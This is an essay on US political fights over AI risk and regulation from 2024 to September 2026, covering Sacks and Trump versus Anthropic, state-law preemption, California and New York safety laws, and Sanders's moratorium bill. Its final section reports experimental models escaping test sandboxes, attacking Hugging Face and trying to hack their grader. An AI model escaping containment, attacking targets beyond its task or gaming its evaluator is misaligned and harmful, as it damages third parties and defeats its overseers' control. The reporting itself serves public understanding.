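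Sacks made the charge against one company, Anthropic, in October 2025. Its co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay comparing modern AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and saying people could tame it only if they admitted it was real (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). On 14 October Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Trump went further eleven months later, when he made the hoax claim.

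The part about state laws is greatly exaggerated. Anthropic supported some, including a California law on frontier AI. But states were passing laws on fake videos, hiring software, chatbots and children, and many of the legislators behind them needed no prompting from an AI company. One was Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who had spent more than 20 years as a teacher and school counsellor.

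The record of which companies supported which rules is the best test of the rest.

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| California bill SB 1047 on frontier AI, 2024 | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft; Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |
| California law SB 53 on frontier AI, 2025 | Anthropic | Trade groups that represent large technology companies |

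Most of the largest companies did not act as if they wanted safety rules as a barrier against competitors. OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state laws. Andreessen Horowitz, which had warned that rules would favour established firms, was on the same side as most of those firms. Vance's description of incumbents pleading for regulation had been fair in May 2023, but by the time of his speech it fitted one leading company much better than the others.

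A narrower version of the charge is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic was a large company by late 2025 and rules that match what it already does would cost it less than they would cost a rival. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The June 2024 version would have required their developers to get outside audits from 2028. Dean Ball, who later helped draft the Action Plan, objected that regulators might lower the threshold over time and restrict who could act as an auditor, which would let auditors charge what they liked. Zvi accepted that a shortage of auditors was possible but thought the expense would be small for a developer that had already spent $100 million. The strictest duties in SB 53, which Newsom signed, fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with ten employees would escape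 both SB 1047's rules and these duties, although Ball's worry about later changes would remain.

A company's lobbying positions cannot establish its motives. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from years of reporting on companies that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He thought the dispute was really about how the technology would develop, since Sacks expected gradual improvement and Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself. Albergotti also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears AI catastrophe. Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried but attacked the company for building the technology anyway, arguing that its example made doing so seem acceptable for anyone.

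Other critics suspect a different financial motive. Roger McNamee, an investor and longstanding critic of the technology industry, argued that companies needed to raise trillions of dollars and began to talk about the probability of doom to make their products look revolutionary. This explains some of the industry's grander language better than the theory of regulatory capture. But it does not explain why so many academics with nothing to sell signed the same warnings, and it is hard to reconcile with Sacks's position, since he was promoting the technology as revolutionary too. Sacks also came from venture capital, and investors in AI start-ups have an interest in light regulation. That doesn't make him wrong about Anthropic, but anyone who rejects Anthropic's arguments because of its interests should treat his the same way.

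Anthropic's leaders replied mostly by stressing how much they agreed with the administration. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the White House in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, dated 21 October, Amodei (2025) strongly agreed with Vance's recent comments on AI. He wanted AI to be a matter of "policy over politics" and said that everyone involved wanted America to secure its lead, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company, but he was a prominent Democratic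 donor and unlikely to persuade many Republicans.

### The ten-year ban and the 99–1 vote

The administration's strongest opposition on AI in 2025 came from within its own party. In May the House passed Trump's budget bill with a provision to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Some Republicans who voted for the bill did not know about the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, one of Trump's best-known allies at the time, said afterwards that she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to it and would have voted no if she had known.

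In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf described two Republican camps that the provision set against each other. The technology right is allied with AI investors and opposes regulation. Woolf placed Musk, Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas in this camp. The populist right is hostile to large technology companies and includes Greene, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and host of the War Room podcast. The two camps had already quarrelled over visas for skilled foreign workers, whom technology companies employ in large numbers.

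The camps disagree mainly about whether technology companies deserve the public's trust. Accepting or rejecting the extinction claim is not what separates them. Musk warned governors about an existential risk in 2017, long before Bannon's audience heard much about AI.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats and could pass the budget bill with a simple majority, so they could lose only three of their own members if every Democrat voted no. Hawley wanted to remove the ban from the bill at once, and Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also rebelled. Cruz, the ban's main supporter, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some kinds of law. Bannon and other opponents angrily pressed Blackburn to drop the deal. Bannon told the Wall Street Journal that night that "these tech bros" could not be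 left unregulated for ten years.

Blackburn abandoned the compromise. Early on 1 July she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed an amendment to delete the ban, and the Senate passed it 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the ban. The margin greatly exaggerates how far senators agreed, since even Cruz, who had spent weeks promoting the ban, voted to delete it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that by one in the morning everyone "realised that the votes weren't there". Senators gain little by going on record for a measure that is certain to fail, especially when its opponents are talking about children.

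### Which dissenters cited extinction

Most of the Republicans who fought the ban gave reasons that had nothing to do with extinction.

| Dissenter | Main reasons | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Angela Paxton, Texas state senator | Protecting children; the ban would undo a new Texas law | No |
| Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors | States' powers to protect their citizens | No |
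| Marjorie Taylor Greene | States' rights; nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years | Only by implication |
| Marsha Blackburn | Children, musicians and other creators | No |
| Josh Hawley | Workers, children, corporate power | Yes, in his bill of September 2025 |
| Steve Bannon | Technology companies that answer to nobody | Yes, in the statement he signed in October 2025 |

Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that wants a more cautious approach, told Woolf that critics' concerns fell into "two big buckets", immediate harms and long-term or existential threats. Immediate harms were much easier to campaign on, and a senator could act on evidence of them without having an opinion about superintelligence. In September 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine appeared before Congress to describe the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Matthew testified that Adam had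 killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him.

Religious objections fit neither category neatly. Brendan Steinhauser, the alliance's chief executive, said the central issue for many on the right was a belief that God gave people a special place on Earth and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, a writer who appears on Bannon's podcast, called trying to create a greater mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake. This objection is close to the fear of permanently losing control of the future, but it does not depend on any estimate of how likely that is. Someone who holds it may oppose superintelligence even if engineers could prove it safe. Other religious conservatives were less hostile. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly".

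Hawley came closer than any other Republican senator to the claim that AI could cause human extinction. On 29 September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers to put any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's old order, through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing it. Companies that broke the rule would pay at least $1 million a day. Testers would look for signs that a system might escape human control or deceive its operators. The department would also have to give Congress options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The two senators' 2023 framework had not mentioned extinction or loss of control. Hawley still spoke mainly about national security, civil liberties and workers when he presented the bill, so a supporter who followed only his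 public remarks might have missed its new concern with loss of control. The bill had not passed by the end of 2025.

On 22 October the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, though all three had signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023. That warning had asked for nothing specific, whereas a ban would have stopped their main project.

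Bannon and Beck may have signed without expecting AI to kill everyone, since the organisers listed economic obsolescence, lost freedom and national security as concerns, as well as possible extinction. Neither man held elected office, but both had large conservative audiences. Allen thought this kind of disagreement was important because people "look to politicians for social proof". Republican voters in late 2025 were getting conflicting cues from their party. Allen said Trump was signalling that the technology leaders were good guys, while Blackburn and Greene were signalling the opposite.

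### The defence bill and the December order

Trump revived preemption in November, calling for a single federal standard and warning that China would otherwise catch up. He asked Congress to put the measure in the defence bill or pass it separately. The defence bill was attractive because Congress passes one every year and members dislike voting against it.

The same people objected again. Greene wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI". In an interview for *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed Sacks, whom he called a representative of technology companies with interests "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Josh Vlasto, spokesman for a pro-AI campaign fund with $100 million to spend, answered for the industry with the race argument,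 asking Weigel whether people would rather have the United States or China in control of the transition. He also said that Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had written a state bill on AI safety, was acting for effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers, many of whom fear an AI catastrophe. Bores said the industry was "searching for a boogeyman".

In early December House Republican leaders gave up on adding the measure to the defence bill and said they would look for another way to pass it. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list could lose some federal money for broadband. The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that without Congress or the courts.

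Trump also told Sacks and another adviser to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and state governments' own purchases of AI. Paxton and Blackburn had therefore won a concession, at least on paper. Trump did not exempt laws meant to prevent a catastrophe, such as California's SB 53, which few of the Republican rebels had mentioned. Before the end of the month Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, signed a version of Bores's bill, which gave the task force another law of this kind to consider.

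## September 2024 to August 2026: Democrats grow more alarmed and Congress divides by party

Democratic legislators introduced California's SB 53 and New York's law on frontier AI, both of which Trump's task force could now challenge. In 2024, some of California's best-known Democrats had campaigned against a stricter bill, partly because they thought extinction risk was too speculative to legislate about.

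### The Democrats' quarrel over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to stop the largest AI models from causing a catastrophe. The bill would have required developers to test their most expensive models and guard against the models' use in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or in making chemical, nuclear or biological weapons. It would also have required a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, the provision that dealt most directly with loss of control. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that Ted Lieu was still asking Congress for a kill switch two years later.

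The state Assembly passed the bill 41 to 16 in late August 2024, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024). One of its co-sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence warning about extinction. Elon Musk also supported the bill, though he and Wiener disliked each other. To win over doubters, Wiener had removed provisions that would have created a state enforcement division and let the attorney general sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened.

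Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, led the opposition from Washington. In a letter published by the committee's Democrats, she told Wiener that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She and seven other California Democrats in the House repeated the point to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August (Roll Call, 2024). Critics on the left had made the same complaint about extinction talk in general the year before.

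Lofgren also objected that no standard tests could show whether a model was capable of causing a "critical harm", so the bill would hold companies to guidance that did not exist. She was right that no such tests existed. That is a reason not to write them into law, but it is also a reason to be careful about releasing a model, since nobody can tell whether it could cause a catastrophe.

Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful" in protecting consumers, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). But Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that around the time he arrived in Congress, she had called AI the most important issue its members would face. On the radio she stressed that California was the home of AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic are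 both based in San Francisco, which she represented. Politico suggested she had a more personal motive, because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for her seat. Pelosi said the story was wrong and that her position had nothing to do with elections.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message (Newsom, 2024) gave two main reasons. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system, so it would impose strict standards on a large model even for trivial tasks.

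His point about small models supports covering more of them. His point about use makes sense for software that decides who gets a loan, because the same program can be harmless in one office and harmful in another. It applies much less well to loss of control, because a system that can deceive its operators and copy itself to other computers is dangerous whatever job it has been given, possibly before anyone outside the company has used it.

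Newsom accepted that there was a problem to solve, writing, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he did not mention extinction. Lofgren praised the veto in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) and said the issue belonged with the federal government. Nathan Calvin, who had lobbied for the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement published by the California State Senate.

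Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires much less. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, tell the state about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They do not have to build a kill switch. The law lists a model escaping its developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen, but its main remedy is disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, the Bores bill, also relies on published safety plans. Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

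These signatures don't prove that leading Democrats had become more worried, because the bills had also become weaker. Newsom may not have changed his mind between vetoing compulsory testing and signing a disclosure law. His more recent decisions are better evidence, because they support outside checks, which companies had fought in 2024. By early September 2026, LaCasse reported, he had signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organisations by January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. A companion law sets up a register of AI auditors.

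### Sanders joins extinction to jobs and electricity bills

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, gave the loudest warnings about AI in Congress. He focused first on employment, and in October 2025 his office published a report estimating that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years.

In early December 2025, about 230 environmental groups asked Congress to freeze construction of new data centres because of their demand for electricity and water. Davidson (2025), in *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium*, found no member of Congress who had called for a complete freeze. Maria Cantwell, who had helped to defeat the ten-year ban on state AI laws, said the groups should be asking for more renewable energy. Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Ron Wyden of Oregon, two of the Senate's more progressive Democrats, also declined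 to endorse a freeze. Sanders called for one the following week. By then, some Democrats had noticed that rising electricity bills were a good way to attack Trump's AI policy, according to Axios' *Democrats target data centers in AI fight* (2025).

On 25 March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat in the House, announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. At the press conference Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", as reported in NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. He also talked about the economy, children and the AI industry's political donations.

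Sanders's Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, opens with a list of warnings from company heads and scientists, most of them about jobs. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe people out comes ninth, between Larry Ellison's prediction of constant surveillance and the size of a data centre that Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana. The bill does not use the word "existential", but it quotes the 2023 letter in favour of a pause and the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

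The bill would ban work on new or upgraded AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on three subjects:

- The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, to make sure that they did not threaten families' health, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers would have to share in the economic gains, and policies would have to prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centres could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and would need local consent and union jobs.

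Even if Congress agreed on safety testing, it would therefore still have to settle union wages before anyone could build. A freeze is an indirect way to prevent extinction. It would slow companies down, because they need enormous data centres to train more powerful models, but they could keep using their existing data centres and improving their methods. The freeze makes more sense as a way to gather supporters, because a family angry about electricity costs and a scientist afraid of superintelligence can back the same bill for different reasons.

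Joining these causes also blurred the meaning of "existential". In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Ocasio-Cortez spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society", but her examples were surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and electricity prices. Kamala Harris had stretched the word similarly in 2023. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the bill in June with nine cosponsors. The March announcement had promised to protect "the future of humanity", but *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) promised to protect "long-term economic and social stability". Her office gave no reason for the change. It may be a detail of drafting, but it meant that a colleague could agree with the summary without believing anything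 about extinction.

Many Democrats did not support the moratorium. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that a moratorium "would be idiocy" because China would move faster. He also found it ridiculous to think that anyone could undo AI's development, Deseret News (2026) reported. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called the idea "China First" in a post quoted by Fox News, and he agreed with Trump's interior secretary that it amounted to surrender. Kathy Castor of Florida, the top Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, told E&E News that she did not support it (*Data center energy bill hits speed bump*). Most lawmakers of both parties had already rejected the idea when Sanders introduced the bill, according to Fortune (2026).

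Sanders had tried to answer the China-race argument with a provision in his bill that would ban exports of AI chips and computers to any country without comparable laws. The ban would hold China back to the extent that its companies still depend on American hardware. Warner and Fetterman did not address the ban in their remarks, or say whether Hinton might be right. Their opposition shows only that a Democrat could reject the moratorium, not what the party thought about extinction.

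### Two counts of Congress

Two attempts to count opinion in Congress help here, though they measured different things.

NOTUS published the better-known count in June 2026. Its reporter collected public statements and AI bills from as many members of Congress as possible, and found enough to sort 256 of the 535 into three groups: generally positive towards AI, generally critical, or mixed. (The party figures, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, add up to 255.) Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15% held the opposite view.

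The reporter acknowledged that classifying members took a lot of judgement. He or she usually counted members who sponsored a bill to preserve state AI laws as critics, and those who argued for faster permits for AI infrastructure as supporters. The count omits more than half of Congress, and members who have said little about AI may well have weaker views than those who have said a lot.

The reporter then emailed the members to ask whether the labels were fair. Democratic press officers replied anxiously that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats were reclassified as mixed as a result. Without those changes, the share of critical Democrats would have been about nine points higher. They included Dave Min of California, who had earlier warned that "we’re going to have a revolution on our hands". The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member moved from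 mixed to positive. So in mid-2026 many Democrats still worried about looking hostile to AI, while Republicans seemed quite comfortable being seen as its supporters.

Several Republicans cited China to explain their support. Members of both parties thought the president mattered. Vince Fong, a California Republican, called Trump's leadership on AI "critical". Magaziner said that Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress".

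*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, came closer to measuring belief in extinction risk. Its author had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for statements on AI by every member of Congress. A second model, GPT-4o, used those statements to score how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work), how worried they were about a risk to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. The author compared the scores with an existing measure of how liberal or conservative each member was.

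For 151 members, the search found no substantial quotes. Among the rest, *What Washington Says About AGI* found that few had publicly taken AGI seriously, and that those who had were not divided by ideology. It named 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders. The parties differed only on the question of danger, where most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats. According to the notes on the 21, nine of the ten Democrats but only four of the ten Republicans had expressed at least some concern about safety, and for one of those four, Dan Crenshaw of Texas, the author wrote "maybe". The other Republicans were mostly concerned about losing to China. Nancy Mace of South Carolina said that if the US fell behind in the AI race, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

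There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The author spot-checked the quotes and found few errors, but called the scores noisy and said much of the extinction graph looked like noise. A model scores politicians' public statements, and one reader with policy experience pointed out that some members say they are concerned about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. A difference between nine people and four could also disappear if a few members gave speeches.

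The two counts are compatible because a member of Congress can have a view about AI in general without having one about extinction. A Democrat who sponsors a bill on electricity prices counts as critical in the NOTUS survey even if they have never thought about superintelligence. Mace takes very powerful AI seriously and wants the US to build it first, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, is on the LessWrong list for much the same reason. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that Congress had divided by party on AI policy by mid-2026. The evidence that it had divided on extinction covers only a couple of dozen members, and Josh Hawley was still among the most worried of them.

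Three of the Democrats on that list had technical training or were getting it. Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, programmed neural networks in the 1990s. Lieu has a computer science degree and has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies, and has complained about people in the industry who try to reassure him without taking the risk seriously. Party doesn't seem to explain their views well, since Foster and Lieu had their own reasons to follow the subject long before their party took a side.

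### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Trump administration had a mixed record on AI safety in 2026. It began the year in a contract dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using on classified systems. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to unrestricted use.

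On 27 February, after Anthropic let a deadline pass, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, noted that the government normally puts this label on foreign adversaries and that the label could prevent military suppliers from working with Anthropic.

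Neither exception was about extinction, but Trump attacked the company in partisan terms. He called its leaders "Leftwing nut jobs", and in a post quoted by Business Today (2026) he called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that wanted to dictate how the military fights. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of inventing fears for profit, whereas Trump was telling Republicans that the AI company best known for warning about catastrophe belonged to the other side. Musk, who had supported SB 1047, agreed with Trump and wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization". Sam Altman, one of Amodei's fiercest rivals, defended the company and said that most of the industry shared its limits.

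Anthropic sued, and in late August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights. She said the Pentagon's continued attempts to work with Anthropic after declaring it a danger were not "consistent with a genuine fear" of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But the Pentagon had also made a parallel designation under a different law, which a federal appeals court upheld on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting, Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s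 Case Next?*, 2026).

### The order of 2 June 2026

During the lawsuit, Anthropic gave the administration a reason to want more oversight. In April it announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to a small group of partners. Newsday (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about the model.

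Officials spent weeks on an executive order that would let companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release, and they argued over who should run the tests. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, compared the plan to the approval of new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the voluntary scheme, and Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign the order on 21 May.

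Trump called it off that morning, when some of them were already on their way. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described a last-minute campaign by Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would amount to licensing in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. On the populist right, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had signed a letter that same week asking Trump to make the government test and approve powerful models before release.

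On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order in private, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order also requires agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and to set up a clearing house with industry for finding and fixing software flaws.

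| Measure | What developers do | Dangers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 (revoked) | Must report the safety tests of the largest models | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse; evasion of human control |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 (not passed) | Must put the largest models through government tests before release | Several, including escape from human control |
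| Trump's draft, May 2026 (unsigned) | May submit models up to 90 days before release | National security risks |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | May give access up to 30 days before release to partners | Hacking abilities |

Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licences. This formally addresses Sacks's worry, but a later president could replace the order as easily as Trump replaced Biden's. The White House also insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

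In practice, the administration was being stricter with Anthropic. Kahn reported that it had stopped the company from giving Mythos to more organisations, on national security grounds, but had not applied the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. By the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic was able to announce another 150 recipients. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the order was a step in the right direction, but he worried that officials could use their discretion against companies they were fighting, such as Anthropic.

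So the president who had revoked Biden's reporting rule now wanted to see some models before their release, but he had not moved closer to the view that AI could cause human extinction. The order deals with people who use AI to break into computers, and it would not cover a model that could deceive its operators but was a mediocre hacker. The two dangers overlap, because a system trying to escape would probably need to break into other computers. But a Republican president could act more easily on hacking, because it could hit American banks within months and he could present it as a matter of defence.

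Hawley supported the order and said he "would go farther" by passing the mandatory testing bill he and Richard Blumenthal had introduced. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) noted that Marsha Blackburn had joined them as a cosponsor. Warner also welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". In August the White House gave a few companies an outline of how the voluntary reviews would work but did not publish the details.

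### Plans for a Democratic House

Other Republicans wanted Congress to act mainly to replace state laws. The White House had sent lawmakers a framework for a single national standard. Townhall's *Republicans and Democrats Can't Agree on How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* quotes Sacks describing it as protecting children, free speech and household electricity bills. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a bill to combine preemption of state laws with some national safety guidelines, though NOTUS expected it to struggle to win support in both parties.

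House Democratic leaders moved more slowly than Sanders wanted. In December 2025, Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries created a commission on AI and the "innovation economy". He hoped companies would "continue to thrive" while Congress stopped bad actors from misusing the technology, according to CQ-Roll Call (2026).

By early September 2026, Foster and Lieu were pressing for a more powerful body, a select committee on AI that Democrats would create if they won the House in November. LaCasse, citing Politico, reported that the committee would have subpoena power to make companies hand over documents and their executives testify. Jeffries was reportedly open to the idea. Foster said that Democrats "can't repeat Republicans' mistake of letting Congress sit on the sidelines". He and Lieu still had to persuade colleagues on the committees that already oversee AI, who would have to share that oversight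 with the new committee.

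## Early September 2026: AI companies warn of catastrophe and the president calls it a hoax

Bill Foster and Ted Lieu were still seeking support for their select committee when a resignation at Anthropic made human extinction a central issue in national politics. Washington was already uneasy. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), OpenAI had reported that experimental models broke out of their secure testing environments, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed break-outs of its own at about the same time, and that both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards.

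### A resignation, then a call to slow down

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the first of seven posts, quoted in the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He meant AI that helps design its successors, so that each generation could arrive faster than the last. He added that the teams developing the technology sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026).

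More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Coxon was a junior employee who had been at Anthropic for four months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that its journalists had heard similar warnings for years from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and many others. It probably helped that people still working at Anthropic agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger estimated the danger at more than 10% "within the next decade". paddo shortened this to "this decade", which would end in about 2030 rather than 2036.

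On 10 September, reporters in Dallas asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. His worry was the usual one about the race with China, that the US would be "put in a very bad position" if it did not win on AI. He estimated the US lead over China at about a year. In the remarks Business Standard reported, he did not accuse anyone of inventing the danger.

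That week Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and hoped others would do the same. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and on 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

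His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He accepted that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But the models had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of models with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards. The botnet would be a catastrophe, but far short of extinction. Because he gave a deadline, people will be able to check his forecast.

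Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advanced without checks. Some of this would need government help because competition law stands in the way of agreements between rivals.
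- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other was complying.

He did not want companies to stop training models. He also thought a pause in 2023 would have made "little sense", because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

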